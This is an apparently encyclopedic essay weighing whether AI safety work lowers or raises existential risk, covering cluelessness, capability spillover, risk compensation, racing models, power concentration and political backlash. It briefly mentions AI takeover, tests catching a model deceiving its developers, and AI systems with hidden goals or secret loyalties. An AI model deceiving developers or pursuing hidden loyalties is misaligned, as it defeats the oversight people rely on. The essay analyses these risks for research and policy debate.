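# Whether efforts to reduce existential risk from AI can be expected to reduce it

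## What would it mean for an intervention to reduce AI risk in expectation?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a catastrophe as a loss of potential, in which humanity either dies out or gains access to the resources of space but fails to use them for anything good. Most discussion of this risk concerns a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from those of the people who built them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a guest on the podcast 80,000 Hours, and his co-authors argue that humanity could also lose control over its future without a takeover, even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators'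 instructions.

An intervention here is any concrete action meant to lower the probability of such a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works on AI safety, gave 80,000 Hours a list of four: research into making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment research), standards and monitoring, a successful AI company that is also careful, and information security. Campaigners also warn the public. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 now support its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation.

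### The expected effect on risk

An intervention's expected effect on risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe with the intervention minus the probability without it, averaged over everything one is uncertain about. If the result is negative, the intervention reduces risk in expectation. The probability without the intervention is harder to estimate because it depends on what would have happened instead, which is rarely nothing. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky imagined a piece of alignment research that excites people, so that they try it instead of some other approach. It fails, and the other approach would have worked, so research that looked harmless on its own terms does enormous damage.

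An expected effect has a sign, which is whether the risk goes down or up, and a size, which is by how much. An intervention backfires when it raises the risk that it was meant to lower. It is tempting to think that the sign depends only on whether help is more likely than harm. It doesn't. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2. Its expected effect is

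0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × (+0.2) = −0.06 + 0.08 = +0.02 percentage points.

A project that is more likely to reduce risk than to increase it can still increase risk in expectation, if the possible harm is sufficiently larger than the possible benefit. If the odds favour the project by three to two, it breaks even when the harm is one and a half times the benefit. At odds of 51 to 49, the harm need only be about 4% larger than the benefit for the project to increase expected risk. So anyone who defends a project by saying that it will probably help also needs to estimate how bad the harm would be if it occurred.

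Most projects may well neither raise nor lower the risk, but that possibility only shrinks a project's expected effect and doesn't change its sign. If the project above had a 90% chance of having no effect, and the possible outcomes kept the same proportions within the remaining 10%, its expected effect would shrink from 0.02 points to 0.002.

An intervention's expected effect is a judgment based on the evidence available beforehand, and its actual effect may be better or worse. For example, a sensible project can turn out to have hastened a disaster.

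### Simple and complex cluelessness

The difference between expected and actual consequences matters a great deal in an older philosophical debate about whether anyone can know the consequences of an action. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts with the example of a person who helps an old lady across the road. The delay shifts both their journeys by a few seconds, and then the journeys of the people they meet. Sooner or later it changes when some couple conceives a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of the decision to help.

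Greaves thinks such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose identity the act affects grows with each generation. She also thinks they don't cancel out, because the sum of many independent random steps tends to move away from zero, by a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps. The remote effects of helping the old lady, whether good or bad overall, are therefore very unlikely to add up to less than the small good of helping her. So nobody can say with much more than 50% confidence that helping her makes the world's actual history better.

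However, this problem mostly disappears when we compare expected effects. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly parallel story in which *not* helping her does, and we have no reason to believe one over the other. If the two stories deserve equal probability, they cancel out in the comparison. Cases like this, where the unforeseeable effects are vast but nothing favours either direction, are called simple cluelessness.

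The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone picking a book of unknown colour from a shelf might give "red" a probability of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (if there are ten possible colours). Greaves concedes this but argues that some restricted version must be right, since people rely on one whenever they bet on an unfamiliar coin or accept the statistics of a medical trial. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is more troubling than she thinks.

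Complex cluelessness is the kind that worries Greaves. It arises in a choice between two actions under three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the first action's unforeseeable consequences would tend, systematically, to be much better than the second's.
2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

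Her main example is a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have fairly good data on the malaria that the nets prevent, and they rank the charity highly because it saves young children's lives. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, through the children themselves, the children they go on to have, and the response of birth rates to lower child mortality. These effects could easily outweigh the direct one. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good or bad, and unlike the two dictator stories, these arguments are not symmetrical. The principle of indifference therefore doesn't apply, and the fact that the debate is unresolved doesn't justify giving each side equal probability.

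Greaves's conditions concern the overall goodness of consequences, but they also apply to the narrower question of risk. Alignment research might lower the probability of catastrophe by making dangerous behaviour easier to detect and correct. It might also raise that probability, by making AI more capable (capability spillover) or by encouraging companies to take more risk because the technology seems safer (risk compensation). These competing reasons are quite different in kind, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. AI is in one respect a harder case than malaria, because a donor who cares only about malaria can ignore effects on population size and consult the malaria data, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes averted.

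Someone in this position may be unable to name a single probability without making it up. Greaves tentatively explores the idea that such a person should have imprecise credences, which are beliefs represented by a set of probability distributions instead of one. In the worked example, if the evidence leaves open whether the possible harm is 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, the expected effect ranges from −0.02 to +0.02, so it could be positive or negative. Acting and not acting may then be incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Greaves also allows that a rational person may just have to settle on a number, after which the ordinary calculation applies as before.

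### Considerations that nobody has weighed yet

People have already thought of all the reasons discussed so far, but Bostrom asks what happens when a new one turns up. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would reverse one's view of which action is best. In his example, a hiker uses a compass to fine-tune her route and works out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. She then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes her calculations worthless because the needle could have been pointing in any direction.

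Crucial considerations can come in series, each reversing the conclusion drawn from the last. Bostrom gives the example of funding nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, however, irresponsible people will build it first, which again favors funding. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think the series ends where he stops.

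In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) bases a broader argument on what he calls unawareness. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone deciding what to do, and others they grasp only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" is only an outline, because it covers a huge range of different futures. Under ordinary uncertainty, by contrast, a gambler doesn't know how the dice will fall but can list every way they might.

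People disagree about how much unawareness there is. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session, the commenter Ben West objected that some supposed examples of unawareness involve risks that people knew about and misjudged. West recalled hearing as early as 2015 that a prominent AI safety organisation was doing net harm by drawing attention to AI. DiGiovanni answered that people may have known of such dangers in outline but given them too little weight because they had not worked out the specific causal pathways. This reply is fair, though it uses "unaware" more broadly than people usually do.

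### Hitting the target and choosing the right one

The concern that an intervention might do harm can involve two doubts, which DiGiovanni (2025) separates in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, using a framework he credits to his colleague Anni Leskelä. Implementation robustness is confidence that an intervention moves its target, such as the probability of AI takeover, in the intended direction without side effects that outweigh the gain, such as a war between great powers. Outcome robustness is confidence that moving the target in that direction makes the future better overall.

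Whether an intervention makes an AI catastrophe less likely is a separate question from whether preventing the catastrophe would make the future better. Someone might be certain that an AI takeover would be terrible but have no idea whether a given research programme makes one less likely. Someone else might have a method that reliably prevents takeover but be unsure whether the humans who stay in charge will run the universe any better than the machines would have. This second question involves the values of future people, the treatment of future minds and, in DiGiovanni's version, possible dealings with alien civilisations. The main question here is whether the probability of catastrophe falls, which also matters to many people who care nothing for the far future.

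### Doubt inside the field

Some people who work in the field share these doubts. In January 2025 Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of astronomical suffering in the future. Clifton (2025) explained that over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of this work's effect on expected total suffering. He had thought it the most important work in the world for six years. He moved part of his time to grantmaking for animal welfare, though he was not confident that this cause avoids the same problem.

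His statement concerned suffering risks, not the risk of extinction from AI. He found it plausible that the problem extends to efforts to improve total welfare in general, but that is a claim about the value of the whole future, not the probability of a catastrophe. The other researchers on the organisation's conceptual team, including DiGiovanni and Leskelä, had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, wrote that they took the arguments seriously and would continue the work. They also pointed to a difficulty particular to suffering risks, which is that the outcomes they want to prevent are unlikely in absolute terms.

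The strongest version of the doubt comes in good part from a few people who worked together, though it has since reached a wider audience. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that an essay competition for critics of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 entries. The three judges did not award the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, and none of them significantly changed their minds. Two of the judges were Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so their verdict is weaker evidence than it sounds.

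Karnofsky has the same unease but has kept working on AI. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him whether the odds that a project does good are more like 60 to 40 or 51 to 49, he put them closer to even than 51 to 49. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) interprets this as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. That inference is hasty, because Wiblin's question had grouped neutral results with harmful ones, and Karnofsky was judging effects on the entire long-run future, including the chance that an AI takeover would have been a good thing. For narrower goals, he thought 60 to 40 was more reasonable.

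The more common view in the field is that much safety research is plainly good in expectation. The argument is that otherwise nobody would think about the dangers until they arrived, and some preparation ought to be better than none. Wiblin told Karnofsky he felt "solidly confident" that in a few decades, work on alignment, security and the inner workings of AI models would look more helpful than harmful, if it mattered at all. Alfour says that the people who warned his campaign about "downside risks" were wrong. His evidence is the number of lawmakers who signed up, which shows that the campaign persuades lawmakers but not that it lowers the risk. Brinkman and colleagues call this gap "hidden failure", meaning that a project can have users, citations and funding and still make matters worse without anyone noticing.

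Wiblin had a better argument. Even if any single project is close to a coin flip, he found it hard to believe that doubling all the safety work in the world would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, reasoning that noise shrinks as the sample grows. Their argument holds only if the average project lowers the risk in expectation. Suppose 100 independent projects have effects that simply add up, and each has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Together they lower the risk with a probability of about 97%. If the possible harm is instead 0.2 points, as in the worked example, the average project raises the risk in expectation, and the 100 projects together raise it with a probability of about 91%.

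## How can work meant to reduce AI risk increase it?

Safety work can speed up AI development, make developers overconfident, draw researchers away from a better approach, intensify a race, help a small group of humans seize power, or provoke a political reaction. It can also have the opposite effect in each case, and it is often unclear which effect is larger.

### Capability spillover

Research that makes AI safer often makes it more useful too. For example, a better way of making AI systems follow instructions also makes them easier to sell. The revenue pays for more chips and researchers, so more capable systems arrive sooner. If they arrive before anyone knows how to control them, the research may have backfired. Critics have made this complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and about the safety-minded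 founders of several AI companies.

The harm comes from losing time for alignment research, and it can be roughly estimated. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that solving alignment would take about 50 years. If progress is steady, each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. A project that brings superintelligence forward by three months would then have to lower the risk directly by more than a quarter of a percentage point to reduce it overall.

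This estimate's main weakness is that it assumes steady progress. McAleese notes that alignment research probably becomes more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble it. If so, a month lost near the end sets alignment research back more than a month lost now. The final period before superintelligence may also be short. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, so three lost months would be a sixth of it.

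Speed could also reduce the danger by shortening the time people are exposed to it. The same model separates state hazard, which builds up for every month that a dangerous system is in use, from step hazard, which comes with each increase in capability because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. At a state hazard of 1% a month, a year's exposure gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe, and getting through the dangerous period faster would avoid some of that risk. But the danger also rises with capability. Reaching a more dangerous system sooner shortens the exposure only if something at the end of the period, such as a reliable method of control, ends the danger.

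The size of the spillover also depends on when companies would have found the same method anyway. If customer demand would have led them to it six months later, discovering it early speeds up AI by six months at most. But the safety benefit also comes only six months earlier, which is an argument for research that companies have little commercial reason to do.

Karnofsky doubts that safety-minded people speed up AI very much. In his October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, because plenty of other people want to win and would take up the investment and much of the talent. Although he would like AI to develop more slowly, he thought that staying away would make things worse overall. He works at the AI company Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he isn't a neutral judge.

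### False reassurance and risk compensation

Karnofsky also imagined alignment research that works but leads people to think the problem is closer to a solution than it is, so they move on to other things. This harm depends on a mistake, but risk compensation doesn't. A developer with good safety methods may reasonably build something more powerful, just as a driver who knows that her brakes are good may reasonably drive faster.

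Safety research can also give developers a reason to slow down, for example when a test catches a model deceiving them. So its effect on their behaviour depends partly on whether the findings are reassuring or worrying, and partly on what was already holding the developers back.

A toy model makes this last point clearer. It is an illustration made up here, not a published result. A developer chooses how capable a system to build, *c*, and existing research fixes the safety level, *s*. The probability of an accident is *c/s*. The developer earns *c* if there is no accident and nothing if there is one, so it maximises

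*c*(1 − *c/s*).

The derivative is 1 − 2*c/s*, which is zero when *c* = *s*/2. The accident probability is therefore 1/2 however good safety gets. If safety doubles, the developer builds a system twice as capable and runs the same risk.

Now suppose that the harm done by an accident is proportional to capability. Expected harm is then *s*/4, so better safety makes it worse. But if a regulator caps capability at 5, the developer can't use the extra safety to build anything bigger, and the accident probability falls as safety improves:

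| Safety level | Capability, no cap | Accident probability, no cap | Expected harm, no cap | Accident probability, cap of 5 | Expected harm, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 20 | 1/2 | 10 | 1/8 | 0.625 |

The probability of an existential catastrophe can rise as well. If only a system with a capability of 8 or more could cause one, then increasing safety from 10 to 20 without a cap raises that probability from zero to 1/2.

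The constant accident probability of 1/2 comes from the particular formula, and small changes to the assumptions can make the probability rise with safety. If an accident also costs the developer a fixed penalty of 5, it chooses a capability of (*s* − 5)/2. The accident probability is then 25% at a safety level of 10 and 37.5% at a level of 20. The penalty makes the developer more careful at every safety level, but it has less effect as the stakes grow. False reassurance increases the risk even more. Without the penalty, a developer who overestimates the safety level by half builds a system with a 75% chance of an accident.

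The effect of better safety depends mostly on what limits the developer. If the developer is held back by fear of accidents, better safety leads it to build bigger systems. If it is held back by the law, or by a shortage of chips, money or ideas, better safety lowers the risk. Better safety also lowers the risk from a developer that ignores accidents, because it was already building the most capable system it could. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a problem with cautious developers. Karnofsky thinks that many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If he is right, that is bad news in general, but it makes risk compensation less likely.

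### The doomed climber

A more radical argument comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. They think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

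1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If one expects an action to make things worse, one shouldn't do it.

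It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that all safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, which doing damage does not. They add that even if safety and danger stay evenly matched, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse with a very powerful system could be disastrous.

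Others reply that mitigation can limit the damage when a failure comes. The philosophers accept this but warn that mitigation could also spread out the times at which failures occur. If damage rises steeply with power, this spread alone raises the expected damage. For instance, if damage is the square of power, a certain failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure at power 2 or power 8 does 34 on average. They concede that some measures are like handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also let her slow her fall.

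The third kind of reply, which they call holism, looks beyond the first failure. People may learn from a serious failure, the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm, or worse disasters may be coming whatever anyone does. The philosophers illustrate the last possibility with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but it would be absurd to let the villagers die for that reason. They answer that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming regardless, and that preventing smaller failures along the way might also bring it sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

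The first premise, that failure is certain, amounts to a prediction that the risk won't fall fast enough. Failure is certain in the long run if its chance stays at 10% a year, but if that chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. Bottlenecks and fluctuations are reasons to worry that the risk won't fall fast enough, but they don't come close to showing that failure is certain.

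The second premise also has a gap. A low fall saves the climber because it ends the climb. An early AI disaster lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe only if it makes people stop, slow down or learn something. If development carries on as before, withholding safety measures adds a smaller disaster to the larger one. The philosophers recognise this problem and say that safety measures have a complicated effect in cases like the village example. Their argument is best read as a warning about safety measures that help developers reach dangerous levels of power without a smaller failure on the way. This is the same situation as in the toy model without a cap. The remedies they mention include restrictions on hardware and bans on some kinds of AI research.

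### Problems that leaders can see and problems they can't

Safety work could also shorten the time available to solve problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from those that are obscure to them or fall in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well deploy it if the remaining problems are hidden from them. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward, leaving less time to solve the hidden ones.

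Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work on making AI more capable. Dai's example of a visible problem is AI models that would help terrorists build biological weapons on request. On this view, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will wait for a solution. A research project can also go from helpful to harmful without changing, if somebody draws attention to the problem it addresses while other problems stay hidden.

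Even if leaders do wait, solving a visible problem sooner brings deployment forward only if that problem would have been the last obstacle. If researchers would otherwise solve one visible problem in 2028 and another in 2030, solving the first in 2027 doesn't change the deployment date, because leaders would still be waiting for the second.

The best reply, from a commenter on Dai's post, is that many visible problems don't delay anything. Dai wrote the post in response to news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. The commenter argued that a mediocre model spec, the document that sets out how the company's AI should behave, wouldn't lead Anthropic to delay a dangerous system. Without Carlsmith's help, the system would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec and a higher risk of takeover. The commenter added that problems are often easiest to solve once they are visible,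 because researchers can then run experiments on them.

Another commenter doubted that leaders would wait even for obvious problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Dai answered a similar objection by limiting the claim to problems likely to delay deployment. This makes the argument more plausible, but it applies to a much smaller share of safety research. The concern is greatest for work on a problem that a company has publicly promised to solve before release, and smallest for work that companies would willingly do without.

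### Drawing people away from a better approach

One commenter argued that Dai's own advice could backfire. If visible problems are visible because they matter, the advice could move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation. Karnofsky describes the same kind of harm in his example of exciting research that displaces a better approach.

The damage a fashionable approach does depends on whether it draws people away from neglected ones. Suppose a neglected approach has a 10% chance of solving alignment and a fashionable one has a 5% chance. If the field can pursue only one, choosing the fashionable one lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. If it can pursue both and their chances are independent, adding the fashionable one raises the chance of success from 10% to 14.5%. An exciting idea may also bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

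Work on an easier problem can also prepare people for a harder one. According to Dai, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that aligning current models builds the knowledge and skills needed to align much more powerful ones. Dai asks in response how much the harder work depends on the easier work, and whether even more obscure problems would be safer to work on. Whether a popular project is a distraction therefore depends on what its researchers would have done instead and whether they will be able to move on when it stops being useful.

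### Racing between developers and states

Safety-minded people can intensify the race to build AI in at least two ways. They can start or join an AI company so that somebody careful is in front, which adds a competitor. They can also persuade a government that AI will be enormously powerful, and the government may then decide that it must get AI first.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses two concepts from Carlsmith to explain why racing is dangerous. The capability frontier is how powerful AI systems have become, and the safety range is how powerful they can be while developers still know how to keep them safe. Racing advances the frontier faster, which leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. It also gives developers a reason to assign more of their human and AI workers to capabilities and fewer to safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)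 adds that a race between the United States and China would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. It would probably also encourage secrecy, making public debate about the risks harder.

It can be hard to judge whether technology controls reduce risk or increase it. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, discussed American limits on chip sales to China with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. The limits might preserve an American lead, but they might also give a huge boost to the Chinese chip makers Huawei and SMIC. Opponents tend to assume that this boost is large, while supporters tend to assume that it is small because China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry. Toner said that she had not seen good evidence either way.

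Better security might also increase risk. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky, Rob Wiblin described a proposal in which the United States and China hold back because each fears that the other has sabotaged its AI. Protecting AI systems against sabotage would then remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky replied that states might go ahead despite that fear, because they worry that their rivals will.

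A lead can also reduce the danger. Karnofsky thinks a country well ahead of its rivals could offer them a deal to stop racing, and that such a deal might be easier to reach than one between equals, where a single country could win by breaking it. He also hopes a competitive company can develop safety measures cheap enough for other companies to copy.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner avoids disaster equals its safety level. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth something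 in between, depending on how hostile the teams are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, sets out three cases: teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. At that level, a team that reduced its safety slightly would gain as much from the better chance of winning as it would lose from the higher chance of disaster.

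If capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.3, a rival can overtake it whenever it chooses a safety level above 0.3, by dropping its own safety to just above zero. To be sure of staying ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level no higher than its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster averages 67%. Surprisingly, more information makes the race in this model more dangerous. Adding a third team raises the probability of disaster to 67% when capabilities are unknown and 75% when they are public. If there are two teams and they are only half as hostile, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 1/2, the probabilities fall to zero and 42%.

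Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing teams cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a race in which unsafe choices brought higher immediate payoffs and faster progress but also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. But each setback hurt only one player, whereas an AI disaster would hit everyone, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when their rivals share the danger.

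The model covers only information about who is ahead, so it doesn't show that companies should keep everything secret. The teams in the model can't inspect each other's safety precautions or make agreements about them, which many transparency proposals are meant to allow.

Safety research also looks better in this model than in the toy model of risk compensation. Suppose research halves how much speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. For two fully hostile teams, the probability of disaster falls from 50% to zero if they know nothing about capabilities, and from 67% to 42% if capabilities are public. The models differ because racing teams have a fixed capability and choose how safe to be, while the developer in the toy model has a fixed level of safety and chooses how much capability to build. In reality developers choose both, so neither model settles whether safety research helps.

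The model also assumes that all the teams understand the danger, which Karnofsky denies is true of the real industry. Suppose instead that one developer ignores safety completely. If it is alone, disaster is certain. If a careful team enters and capabilities are public, the careful team is ahead half the time and can take some precautions, so the probability of disaster falls to 83%. But if the existing developer is careful and has no rivals, the probability starts at zero, and the entry of a second, hostile team raises it to 50% or 67%. Whether founding a careful company raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on who is already in the race.

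### AI takeover and human takeover

A safeguard against AI takeover may help a small group of people take over instead. Leaders who want to seize power today need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that reliably follow orders would weaken this check. Wiblin made this point about military equipment in the Toner interview, and suggested to Karnofsky that a group planning a power grab could use alignment research to direct its AI more reliably.

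Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-enabled coups, describes three versions of the threat in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. AI systems might be loyal to a single leader, they might have secret loyalties, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that AI tools for surveillance, persuasion and control could let such a group entrench its rule. Permanent rule of this kind might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if no AI had escaped human control.

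Policy raises the same difficulty. Toner told 80,000 Hours that many people worried about extinction would like only a few companies to build advanced AI, because a small group can coordinate more easily and is easier to regulate. She sees the logic, but she says that if the plan works, very few people will control an extremely powerful technology, and history suggests that this goes badly. Strict rules might have the same effect by keeping new competitors out, even if legislators meant well.

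Spreading advanced AI widely makes a coup harder than concentrating it would, but it also means more developers, any of whom might be careless. Toner favours neither extreme and admits that she doesn't know how to find the middle ground.

The better choice depends heavily on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is, and Wiblin noted that well-informed people's estimates of a catastrophic loss of control range from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose a policy cuts the probability of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds one percentage point to the probability of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 50% would expect the policy to remove ten points of takeover risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect it to remove only 0.02 points, less than the point it adds. The policy breaks even at 5%, well within the range of estimates. DiGiovanni, who collected many of these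 examples in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the effects precisely enough to say whether they are good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary choice.

Some measures avoid trading one kind of takeover risk for the other. Wiblin's best example is research on detecting hidden goals in AI models, which could reveal both a goal that emerged by accident in training and a loyalty that somebody put there on purpose. Toner suggested requiring more disclosure from AI companies and building up technical expertise in government. Measures like these can still backfire in other ways, for example by giving developers false reassurance.

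### Political backlash

Campaigns for AI safety can also create opponents. Karnofsky thinks this is more likely in AI than in global health, where almost everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, whatever someone is trying to do, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite". The harm can start with annoying one person. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours he had heard many stories of people who did excellent safety work but badly annoyed someone, and he joked that this might be why everyone goes extinct.

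A backlash may not last, however. In 2024 a California bill on AI safety, SB 1047, met with what Toner described as rage and fearmongering, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then set up an expert commission, which made a second bill possible. Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, drew on the commission's report for SB 53, which attracted much more support and passed the legislature in 2025. Toner considers SB 53 a triumph of sensible policymaking.

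Whether a campaign does more good than harm therefore depends on what remains after the first reaction, such as a commission, a law or a group of enemies. Karnofsky prefers measures that companies have already tried out and made cheap, because very large demands tend to cause very large backlashes. He is also wary of the common idea that giving governments the *option* to act on AI is harmless. Nobody knows who will be in power when a government uses that option, or what they will use it for.

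## Can anyone tell whether past efforts raised or lowered the risk?

Nobody can check directly whether an intervention has changed the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there has been only one history and no such catastrophe has occurred in it. If people are still here in 2060, a safety project may have saved them, done nothing, or made things worse while humanity got lucky, and the world would look the same in each case.

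Doctors have a similar problem with any single patient, who might have recovered without treatment. They get round it by comparing many treated patients with many untreated ones. Suppose researchers could do this with whole worlds, and an intervention lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. By ordinary statistical standards, they would want at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (5% significance) and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of worlds they would need in each group is roughly

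(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ (0.10 − 0.09)² ≈ 13,500.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-positive rate and the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The middle term reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. Even if the intervention halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, they would need about 430 worlds in each group.

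The outcome in a single world is still evidence of whether the intervention worked, but very little. Someone might think the intervention equally likely to have cut the risk from 10% to 9% or to have left it at 10%. Humanity's chance of survival is 91% if the intervention worked and 90% if it didn't, so seeing humanity survive should raise her confidence that it worked from 50% to 50.3%. A catastrophe, if anyone survived to observe it, would lower her confidence to about 47%.

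Historians can make sensible claims about causes without rerunning history, by breaking a long causal story into steps and looking for evidence about each one. For AI safety, letters and court records can provide good evidence of whether an intervention changed what people did. It is harder to say whether that changed the speed or direction of AI development, because the answer depends on what other people would have done without the intervention. There are no data on whether a given change in AI development made a catastrophe more likely.

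### Warnings that helped to found AI companies

From about 2000, a small group of writers argued that people might soon build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could kill everyone. The best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. They hoped their warning would lead talented people to work out how to make such machines safe before anyone built them. Some people did start working on safety, but others concluded that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else, and set out to build it.

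Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century. By then he had founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who began worrying about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested.

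Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and that December he, Musk and several others founded OpenAI. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an AI dictatorship, which they both feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

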